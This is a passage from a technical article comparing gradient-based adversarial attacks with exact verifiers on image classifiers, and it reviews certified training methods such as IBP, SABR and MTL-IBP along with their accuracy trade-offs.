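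The error was much larger than average in many individual cases, where the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack found. At any radius between the two distances, an evaluator who relied on the attack would wrongly count the image as robust.

Carlini and colleagues attribute these errors to local minima. Gradient descent can settle at a point that no small step improves, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. To check this, they moved the starting image a small step towards Reluplex's adversarial example and ran the search again. Gradient descent then reached that example much more often.

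The errors also clustered by image. For a handwritten 9 on the adversarially trained network, Reluplex's examples were 21% to 47% closer to the original image than the attack's, depending on the target digit. In the most extreme cases, the first gradient steps led away from the nearest adversarial example for most of the target digits. Running the same attack on more targets therefore protects less against such errors than it may seem to.

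*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) reports a much larger test of the same kind. It compares the exact distances found by Tjeng and colleagues' verifier with the distances to the closest adversarial examples found by a pool of attacks, which included PGD, Carlini-Wagner and random noise. The test covered 18 small networks and about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10.

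These figures also leave out unsolved cases, which made up 12% of the total for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training slightly increased the pool's error on two of the MNIST designs, from 1.5% to 2.5% on a fully connected network and from 3.4% to 4.3% on a convolutional one. So PGD training may make the nearest adversarial examples a little harder to find, but on these networks the effect is tiny compared with the increase in distance that Carlini and colleagues measured.

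### Why the adversarially trained network was easier to verify

Reluplex solved more than twice as many cases for the adversarially trained network as for the ordinary one. This is surprising because the search had to examine larger radii, which usually leave more ReLUs unstable.

Carlini and colleagues considered whether the adversarially trained network relied less on the nonlinearity of its ReLUs. For each case, they counted the ReLUs that switched on or off between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks. But the count covers only two images per case, so the networks may still have differed in how many ReLUs were unstable over the whole perturbation set.

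The 2023 experiments point in the same direction, though the effect is smaller. The share of cases in which the verifier found the exact distance was never lower after adversarial training:

| Network | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 filters | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8 filters | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one convolutional layer, 8 filters | 81.2% | 82.5% |
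| CIFAR-10, one convolutional layer, 20 filters | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 100% | 100% |

Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained network took 39 times as long to verify as a certifiably trained one of the same design. Both findings can be true, since adversarially trained networks may be easier to verify than ordinarily trained ones but still much harder than certifiably trained ones. If one defence makes a network easier to analyse than another, an incomplete analyser can prove different radii for the two networks even when they are equally robust.

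### AI2's comparison of three defences

Gehr and colleagues compared defences on a convolutional digit classifier that was far too large for Reluplex. They trained an undefended version and three defended ones:

- One had an extra term in its loss for FGSM examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed.
- Another used ensemble adversarial training, which is similar but also includes attacks computed on other networks.
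- The last used PGD adversarial training, following Mądry and colleagues.

The researchers used the published code for each defence and trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training images) with the FGSM term, 12 epochs with the ensemble and 10,000 steps with PGD. The amount of training differed as well as the method, so the results do not compare the three methods under equal conditions.

They then drew 20 images at random. For each image and network, they ran a six-step binary search for the largest bound δ at which AI2, using single zonotopes, could prove robustness. They call the result the verified bound.

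| Defence | Mean verified bound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.026 |
| FGSM term | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| PGD training | 0.209 |

The PGD-trained network had the highest verified bound on all 20 images, and its mean bound was eight times that of the undefended network. Gehr and colleagues concluded that PGD training significantly increases provable robustness against FGSM, while the other two defences help only slightly.

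The small differences in the table deserve less weight. If a search starts with the range from 0 to 1, for example, six halvings leave steps of about 0.016. The gap of 0.005 between the undefended network and the one with the FGSM term would then be about a third of a step, and each network's figure is an average over only 20 images.

### The line along the FGSM direction

The verified bounds are not radii of the perturbation sets in the previous sections. Gehr and colleagues defined a much smaller region, which contains only the images that FGSM can produce with different step sizes:

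$$L_{N,x,\delta} = \{x + \varepsilon \cdot \rho_{N,x} : 0 \le \varepsilon \le \delta\}$$

Here ρ is the direction that FGSM computes for network N at image x. The region is a line segment that starts at the original image and, if every pixel has a nonzero gradient, ends at a corner of the cube with radius δ. For a 28-by-28 image, the cube has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and AI2's proof covers only the segment to one of them.

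A network with two pixels illustrates how little this can mean for local robustness. Let both pixels have the original value 0.5, let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to them, and let the margin be

$$m = 1 - d_1 + d_2 - 30 \cdot \text{ReLU}(d_2 - 0.05)$$

At the original image the margin falls if we raise the first pixel or lower the second, so FGSM moves in the direction (1, −1). After a step of size t the margin is 1 − 2t, which is positive for every t below 0.5, so an analyser can correctly report a bound of almost 0.5 along this line. But raising the second pixel by 0.1 and leaving the first unchanged gives a margin of 1 + 0.1 − 1.5 = −0.4, so the network is not locally robust at ε = 0.1. Its true radius is about 0.083.

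PGD with several restarts can easily break this network within the cube of radius 0.1, although AI2 has proved it resistant to FGSM at that radius. A quarter of random starts in the cube raise the second pixel by more than 0.05, and from there the gradient leads to the error. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only a single-step attack from the original image.

The line region also favours defences that obfuscate gradients. If training makes the gradient at the original image point away from the adversarial examples, the line will too, and the verified bound can be large. The low bounds for the FGSM term and the ensemble indicate that these two defences gained little from this, but AI2's result alone can't rule it out for the PGD-trained network. Other evidence counts against it, including Carlini and colleagues' exact distances, which cover the whole cube.

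It is also unclear whether Gehr and colleagues computed a new direction for each network. The symbol ρ has the network N as a subscript, and they define FGSM as an attack on a particular network, which suggests that they did. But they describe selecting an image and computing the direction before they describe the search "for each network", so all four networks may have shared one direction, perhaps that of the undefended network.

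If the attack direction was computed separately for each network, the proof rules out a successful FGSM attack by someone who knows that network's weights, for every step size up to the bound. If the undefended network's direction was used for every network, the proof for a defended network covers only images designed to fool the undefended one. An attacker with access to the defended network could compute a new direction, and the bound of 0.209 would not apply to it.

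### A weak network or a loose analysis

Even on the line, a low verified bound may come from a weak network or a loose analysis, as in AI2's tests on brightened images. A line segment is a zonotope with one noise symbol, so AI2 represents the line exactly, and any looseness arises as AI2 analyses the network's layers.

Gehr and colleagues could have narrowed down the explanation with little computation. The line is one-dimensional, so running the network at a few hundred points along it would usually show roughly where the first error occurs. If the undefended network first erred at 0.03 on average, its verified bound of 0.026 would be close to the true value. If it first erred at 0.25, most of the apparent advantage of PGD training would come from the analysis, because the PGD-trained network's 0.209 is also only a lower bound. The comparison reports only verified bounds, so it proves that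 the PGD-trained network has some resistance to FGSM but not that the other networks have less.

In a shorter summary of the work, Gehr and colleagues say more cautiously that the defences produced networks that differ in "how amenable they are to verification" with AI2. This wording fits the evidence better than a ranking by robustness, although Reluplex's exact results for the tiny network make it likely that part of the difference in robustness is real.

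Gehr and colleagues do give bounds on both sides for one image, a handwritten 0. The undefended network classified it as a 9 after an FGSM step of size 0.3. For a network trained with PGD, AI2 proved that no FGSM step of size 0 to 0.3 changes the classification. This comparison is sound because it sets a counterexample for the undefended network against a proof for the trained one, but it covers only one image and a single-step attack.

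## How far attacks overstate robustness

On a small, adversarially trained digit classifier, PGD at ε = 0.1 failed to break 90.97% of the MNIST test images, while an early incomplete analyser proved only 84.59% robust. The difference is 638 of the 10,000 images. For each of them, either PGD missed an adversarial example or the analyser failed to prove a robust image robust. The two kinds of error add up to the whole gap:

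$$\text{empirical} - \text{certified} = (\text{empirical} - \text{true}) + (\text{true} - \text{certified})$$

An attack and an incomplete analyser give only the total gap between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy. Working out how much of that gap comes from the attack and how much from the analyser requires the true robust accuracy, which takes a complete verifier to find. Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on all 10,000 images, which took about ten hours on eight processors, and got a definite answer for each. The true robust accuracy was 90.26%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for 71 images, and the analyser had failed to prove that 567 robust images were robust.

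An adversarial example that no attack finds can still be a threat, because an attacker who has the weights can run a verifier too. MIPVerify needed less than four seconds per image on this network.

### MIPVerify's results as accuracies

Tjeng and colleagues reported error rates, which convert to these accuracies:

| Network | Trained on | ε | Not broken by PGD | True robust accuracy | Earlier proofs |
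|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD examples | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD examples | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | none |
| MNIST, fully connected | Semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 88.49% | 69.19–85.64% | 65.23% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear-program bound | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear-program bound | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
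| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear-program bound | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear-program bound | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Linear-program bound | 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 95.55% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Linear-program bound | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 58.02% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Linear-program bound | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 46.41% |
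| CIFAR-10, residual | Linear-program bound | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 21.48% |

PGD overstated robustness on every network, but the earlier proofs understated it by a larger margin in the five rows with an exact result. Maleki and Adibi describe the same pattern for networks trained with PGD, which often do well under complete verifiers even though common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs.

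MIPVerify ran out of time on 3% of the images for the adversarially trained convolutional network, so PGD may have overstated the network's robust accuracy by anywhere between 0.11 and 3.11 percentage points.

These two adversarially trained networks may also be easier to analyse than most. Tjeng and colleagues trained both with a penalty on large weights, which pushes many weights to zero. They found on another network that zero weights speed up verification. They also trained the fully connected network at ε = 0.15, a larger radius than the one they tested. They do not give the number of PGD steps or restarts with these results, so a more thorough attack might have missed fewer images.

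A complete verifier with a slow solver can find adversarial examples for fewer images than PGD does. Tjeng and colleagues repeated the test of the small convolutional network trained on the linear-program bound, at ε = 0.1, with the free solver GLPK in place of the commercial Gurobi. The verifier timed out on almost 4% of the images, and its counterexamples lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy only to 96.50%, compared with 95.89% for PGD.

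### Misses at larger radii

PGD's error grew quickly with the radius for the small convolutional network. The next table includes only images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation.

| ε | Images with an adversarial example | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

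Each row describes a separate network trained for that row's radius, so the growth could come from the training instead of the radius. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of the radius. They appear to have tested one digit classifier at three radii, since the clean accuracy is 98.34% each time. Their attack used 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts, and their exact solver was limited to ten minutes per image.

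| ε | Not broken by PGD | Proved robust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.10% | 95.52% | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 93.88% | 91.95% | 1.93 |
| 0.4 | 89.66% | 85.12% | 4.54 |

The differences are upper limits on what PGD missed, because Gowal and colleagues counted an image as attackable when the solver ran out of time. Time-outs may also become more common as the radius grows, so this evidence is only suggestive.

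To see which images PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues also grouped the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example and attacked each from a single random start. PGD almost always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. This is partly because an attack can find an adversarial example that is farther away than the nearest one. If the nearest is always 12% closer than the one the attack finds, as it was on average in Carlini and colleagues' tests, the attack fails at ε = 0.1 whenever the nearest is between 0.088 and 0.1 away.

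At the same distance, PGD also succeeded less often against networks trained for a larger radius. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit the drop in PGD's success near ε by training a network so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the radius. The network would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable.

### Why gradient attacks miss

PGD follows the gradient downhill on the margin, so its starting point largely determines where it ends up. Tjeng and colleagues explain its failures in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which the search reaches it. If these basins together fill a share p of the perturbation set, r independent random starts all fail with probability

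$$(1 - p)^r$$

A network with one pixel shows how a basin shrinks as the adversarial examples move towards the edge of the set. Let d be the change to the pixel, let ε be 0.1, and let the margin be

$$m = 0.5 + 2d - 200 \cdot \text{ReLU}(d - b)$$

When d is below b, darkening the pixel lowers the margin, so PGD darkens it until d = −0.1. The margin there is 0.3, which is the lowest value for d below b but not for the whole range. With b = 0.06, adversarial examples start at about d = 0.063, and only the 20% of random starts above 0.06 lead to them. The chance that ten random starts all fail is 11%. With b = 0.09, adversarial examples start at about d = 0.093, 5% of starts succeed, and the chance that ten all fail is 60%. In both cases, extra steps from a failed start would not help.

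Gowal and colleagues give a real example, a handwritten 8 that they attacked with PGD at ε = 0.1, again with 200 steps and ten random starts. The network still labelled the worst image PGD found as an 8, but an exhaustive search found another image within the same radius that the network labels as a 2. The search was presumably done with the mixed-integer solver they use elsewhere in the paper, with Tjeng and colleagues' encoding, because no program could try all the images one at a time. They chose this image to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often PGD fails.

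An attack can also stop too soon. Five steps of size 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.05, so an attack that starts at the original image cannot reach a corner of the cube at ε = 0.1. Even with many small steps, the sign of the gradient can flip back and forth across a bend in the function, so the search makes little progress.

The attack's loss can also reduce the gradient to zero. Suppose the correct class's score leads every other class's by at least 1.1. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes neither the labels it assigns nor its true robust accuracy, but the lead is now at least 110. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to the probabilities of the wrong classes, which are now at most about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stays where it is. An attacker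 who divides the scores by 100 before computing the loss gets a useful gradient again.

### Obfuscated gradients

Some defences appeared robust almost entirely because of failures of this kind. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

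For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of ten grey levels before passing the image to the network. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. The network itself may be as fragile as before. An attacker can get around the rounding by computing the scores with the real defence but computing the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful, and the attacker can check any resulting image on the real defence.

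Other defences add random changes to the image or the network, so that each gradient points in a different direction. An attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

Running an attack with ε large enough to allow any image can reveal that the attack is failing. The attacker could then replace a 3 with a picture of an 8, so a working attack should succeed on almost every image. If the network still classifies many images correctly, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

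Obfuscated gradients cannot inflate certified accuracy in this way, because the validity of a proof does not depend on gradients. (Networks built with hidden counterexamples can fool verifiers too, as *No Soundness in the Real World* demonstrates, but they exploit rounding errors in computer arithmetic.)

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Attacks have improved since these early tests, partly because they use more steps and restarts. Gowal and colleagues tested digit classifiers trained on the same linear-program bound as most of Tjeng and colleagues' networks. The table compares the results in percentage points.

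| ε | Missed by PGD, small convolutional network (Tjeng and colleagues) | Most that PGD could have missed (Gowal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 3.09 | 0.76 |

The two groups trained their networks separately, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, from 2020, has become the usual stronger test. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), one of many papers that use it, lists its four attacks:

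- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss that divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this loss unchanged.
- FAB looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes.
- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's scores, so it works even when the gradients are useless.

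AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only networks whose gradients are generally nonzero and whose output does not vary from run to run, because AutoAttack is less reliable on others.

AutoAttack can give much lower accuracy figures than PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies fast adversarial training, which uses a single gradient step. A wide residual network trained with the paper's own method had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 of 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. At least one in six of the images it classified correctly under PGD therefore had an adversarial example. In an extreme case of catastrophic overfitting, a network of the same design trained with plain FGSM had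 a clean accuracy of 84.89% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.00%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers using FGSM and PGD instead of the stronger AutoAttack, because AutoAttack pushes almost all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack changes images in ways that are easy to detect. However, local robustness fails if any image in the perturbation set is misclassified, whether or not the change is easy to detect. And if a stronger attack with the same ε makes the networks misclassify nearly all the images, differences between networks under a weaker attack may mostly reflect how well that attack works on each.

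### AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN on the same networks

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran both AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN on seven-layer convolutional networks. Their training method, AD-CERT, combines a loss on PGD examples with a loss computed from box bounds. One of their three datasets was TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes.

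| Dataset | ε | Not broken by AutoAttack | Proved robust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

AutoAttack's error is at most the figure in the last column, since some of the unproved images may be robust. For the MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the error is at most two images in 10,000. On these networks, AutoAttack's result alone would have been close to the true robust accuracy.

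The agreement depends on the training, however. Melis and colleagues trained another set of networks of the same design with CC-DIST, a rival method that also combines adversarial training with box bounds, and checked them with the same verifier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 69.97% of the images survived AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN proved only 59.80% robust. The corresponding figures for AD-CERT in this comparison were 68.38% and 65.20%. CC-DIST therefore did better than AD-CERT under AutoAttack even though fewer of its images were proved robust. We can't tell which network is more robust, because the range from 59.80% to 69.97% contains the whole range for AD-CERT.

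Verifiers can prove almost no robustness for networks trained with adversarial training alone. AD-CERT starts from such a network, called the teacher, whose outputs guide the training of the certified one. The CIFAR-10 teacher at ε = 2/255 kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any of the certified networks. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images for each of their five teachers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It verified none of them, and they record the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero.

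Ten images are too few to support such a low figure. A verifier that could prove 25% of all test images robust would still fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. Still, the result shows how little is known about these teachers. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 98.97%, but α,β-CROWN again proved none of the ten images robust. MIPVerify had certified 92.79% at the same radius for Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had only two convolutional layers.

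The vision transformers in Ladner and colleagues' competition report give better evidence about attacks on adversarially trained networks. All 200 images had survived PGD with 1,000 restarts. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them robust, left the other 77 undecided, and found no adversarial examples. If the 123 were a random sample, the share of images for which PGD missed an adversarial example would be below 2.5% with 95% confidence. But they are the images on which the verifier finished, and missed adversarial examples could be more common among the other 77.

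### Large adversarially trained networks

Nobody can yet measure AutoAttack's error on a network if a complete verifier can decide almost none of the images. Gowal and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At ε = 1/255, their adversarially trained network kept 29.97% accuracy under PGD, but they could prove nothing useful about it. They also trained a network of the same design for provable robustness, but the exact solver was too slow even for that one, so they had to use box bounds, which proved 6.13% of the images robust.

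The exact results for small networks are a weak guide to larger ones. Tjeng and colleagues' data do not fit well with the idea that attacks work best on networks that are easy to verify, whose few unstable ReLUs keep them close to linear within the perturbation set and should make their gradients more reliable. Their convolutional network for ε = 0.4 had only 173 unstable ReLUs out of 4,804, yet PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images. The fully connected adversarially trained network had 55 out of 400, and PGD missed 12%. Both the radius and the training differed, so this comparison cannot be used to predict what share of vulnerable images PGD would miss on a larger network.

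The wide residual network with an AutoAttack accuracy of 42.43% has about 36 million parameters, far more than the adversarially trained networks whose robustness verifiers have determined. At least 57.57% of the test images are either already misclassified by this network or have an adversarial example within 8/255. We don't know whether nearly all of the remaining images are robust or far fewer.

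## Adversarial training compared with training for provable robustness

Verifiers can prove very little about most large adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training may make a network easier to verify than ordinary training does, but only as a side effect, because its loss does not depend on how hard the proofs are. Certified training uses an analyser in the training loop instead of an attack, so it adjusts the weights to improve the analyser's bounds.

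The two kinds of training estimate the same quantity, the worst loss over the perturbation set, and err in opposite directions. The attack's estimate is too low or exactly right, and the analyser's is too high or exactly right:

$$L_{\text{PGD}} \ \le\ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \ \le\ L_{\text{ver}}$$

### Interval bound propagation

In 2018, Mirman and colleagues introduced DiffAI, which used an analyser to train networks. It followed soon after AI2, an analyser Mirman had also worked on. An analyser computes its bounds with ordinary arithmetic, so a training program can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the bounds and improve them by gradient descent, as with any other loss.

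DiffAI trained networks with box bounds, as did Gowal and colleagues' interval bound propagation (IBP) in the same year. For each wrong class j, IBP computes a box lower bound on the correct class's lead over j throughout the perturbation set. With that bound written as an underlined m with index j, the loss is

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

This is the cross-entropy for an imaginary image on which every wrong class scores as high, relative to the correct class, as the bounds allow. No permitted image can have a higher loss. As with the exact worst-case loss, a value below log 2 proves the image robust.

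At the start of training the boxes are far too wide for this, because most linear and convolutional layers multiply the width of a box by between 10 and 100 (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, *Certified Training*, 2022). Gowal and colleagues therefore began with the ordinary loss and a tiny radius, then gradually increased the radius and shifted weight to the IBP loss.

Boxes have mostly trained better networks than tighter bounds have. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites earlier findings that the losses from tighter relaxations are less smooth, jump suddenly and react strongly to small changes in the weights, which makes gradient descent harder. A compromise called CROWN-IBP uses boxes for the hidden neurons and linear bounds for the outputs. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was about one percentage point higher than IBP's at ε = 2/255 and almost three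 points lower at 8/255.

### SABR and MTL-IBP

Two later methods combine the attack's estimate with the analyser's. SABR, from Müller and colleagues, runs PGD to find an adversarial image, then applies IBP to a smaller box of radius λε around it, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the box extends outside the perturbation set, SABR moves it back inside. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP, and as λ approaches 0 the method approaches adversarial training.

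MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{PGD}}$$

Neither loss is a sound bound. The first network used above to compare boxes with zonotopes makes this easy to see. Its one input x lies between −1 and 1, and its margin is ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x) − 0.5. The smallest margin is 0.5, at x = −1, but boxes give a lower bound of −0.5. For positive x the margin is flat, so a PGD search that starts at x = 0.4 stays there. If the network has two classes, the losses are as follows:

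| Estimate of the worst-case loss | PGD stuck at x = 0.4 | PGD reaches x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| IBP | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| True worst case | 0.47 | 0.47 |

SABR's small box gives exactly the worst-case loss when PGD finds the worst point, but when PGD misses it, both SABR and the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.2 fall below the worst-case loss. A low training loss under either method therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a verifier still has to check the finished network, as it would after adversarial training. The verifier is much more likely to succeed on a network trained with SABR or MTL-IBP than on an adversarially trained one.

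### Results on one architecture

Early comparisons of these methods often took rivals' results from older papers, which had used other verifiers and training schedules. Mao and colleagues implemented the methods in one code library and tuned each on the same seven-layer convolutional network. They also fixed some faults in earlier code, such as inconsistent batch normalisation in several implementations. This step rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch of images, and some programs used different averages for different parts of the loss.

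The adversarially trained networks were attacked with AutoAttack, and the certifiably trained ones with PGD and the counterexample search of MN-BaB, a complete verifier that also supplied the proofs. The table adds two MTL-IBP networks of the same type, verified with α,β-CROWN, from the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean | Not broken by attacks | Proved robust |
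|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| | SABR | 99.08% | 98.47% | 98.40% |
| | MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.44% | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| | SABR | 98.66% | 94.46% | 93.68% |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
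| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| | MTL-IBP (2026) | 83.54% | not given | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| | MTL-IBP (2026) | 57.19% | not given | 35.49% |

The zeros for PGD are based on ten images per network, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. They probably do not independently confirm the zeros that Melis and colleagues report for their adversarially trained teachers, because both groups were probably describing the same networks. The teachers' accuracies under AutoAttack on MNIST at 0.1 and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 match the PGD figures here to two decimal places.

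### What each kind of training gives up

Adversarial training keeps most of the clean accuracy but does not provide proofs of robustness. On CIFAR-10, this network reaches 91.27% clean accuracy with ordinary training, and PGD training at 2/255 lowers that by less than three percentage points.

IBP has the opposite trade-off. At 2/255 it loses almost 24 points of clean accuracy, but the attack and the verifier disagree on only 0.11% of the images, so we know the network's true robust accuracy almost exactly. MTL-IBP recovers about 11 points of clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy by more than eight, but the verifier leaves 3.3% of the images undecided.

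Training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy more when the task is harder for the network. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is only 0.3 points below that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it is 24 points below that of the PGD network, whose robust accuracy is at most half a point higher than what the verifier proved for MTL-IBP. An operator who expects few attacks would probably prefer the PGD network for the CIFAR-10 task.

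A refinement of adversarial training called EDAC is stronger than PGD training, though. An EDAC-trained network kept 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, well above the empirical accuracy of any certifiably trained network in Mao and colleagues' comparison. Their verifier could not prove any robustness for the EDAC network either.

Part of the cost of IBP comes from neurons that it switches off. Müller and colleagues counted active ReLUs in CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255, and used box bounds to count those that were unstable over the whole perturbation set:

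| Training | Active on a single image | Unstable over the set |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

An inactive ReLU doesn't widen the boxes, but it also doesn't help classify the image. Networks trained with SABR have almost as many active neurons as those trained with PGD, and few unstable ones.

The 65.5% for PGD is an upper limit, because boxes are loose on such a network and many of those ReLUs may be stable. Mao and colleagues ran MNIST networks on 50 randomly altered copies of each image and counted the ReLUs that switched, which gives a lower limit on the number that are unstable. By this count, adversarial training left many more unstable ReLUs than certified training did, about three times as many for EDAC as for IBP at ε = 0.1, but both left far fewer than ordinary training.

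Outside the cube, neither kind of training is consistently better. Mao and colleagues tested digits with other corruptions and found that certified training helped more on images reduced to outlines by an edge filter, while adversarial training helped more on images with added stripes. Neither improved on ordinary training when the brightness was altered.

### The best trade-offs of each method

A table with one row per method shows only one of the trade-offs each method can make between clean and certified accuracy. In MTL-IBP, for example, raising α gives more proofs but lowers clean accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the original MTL-IBP results were 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, while Mao and colleagues obtained 78.82% and 64.41% after retuning. A new method that scored 80.0% and 64.0% would have higher certified accuracy than the original result and higher clean accuracy than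 the retuned one. Its developers could claim an improvement by choosing which result and metric to compare, even if MTL-IBP could reach the same point with a different α.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared methods by their Pareto fronts, the settings that no other setting of the same method matches on either clean or certified accuracy while beating them on the other. They searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the same seven-layer architecture. After each trial, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the search moved to the settings most likely to extend the front. They ran 100 trials per method from each of three random starts. The search avoided extremes, such as CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 with less than 60% clean or 40% certified accuracy, because SABR and MTL-IBP can otherwise turn into plain adversarial training.

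In nearly every case the search found settings that beat the published ones. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than 1% in both accuracies over earlier results, and CROWN-IBP gained almost 6% in clean accuracy. The two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, did better with longer training on the ordinary loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

The effect on the ranking depends on the radius. At 2/255 the newer methods remain clearly better, and only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. SABR generally does best when clean accuracy has priority, while MTL-IBP reaches a slightly higher maximum certified accuracy. At 8/255 all four methods contribute and differ only modestly. IBP and CROWN-IBP have the highest certified accuracy when clean accuracy is high, and the newer methods do better only when certified accuracy has priority. Kaulen and colleagues conclude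 that progress at larger radii has stalled.

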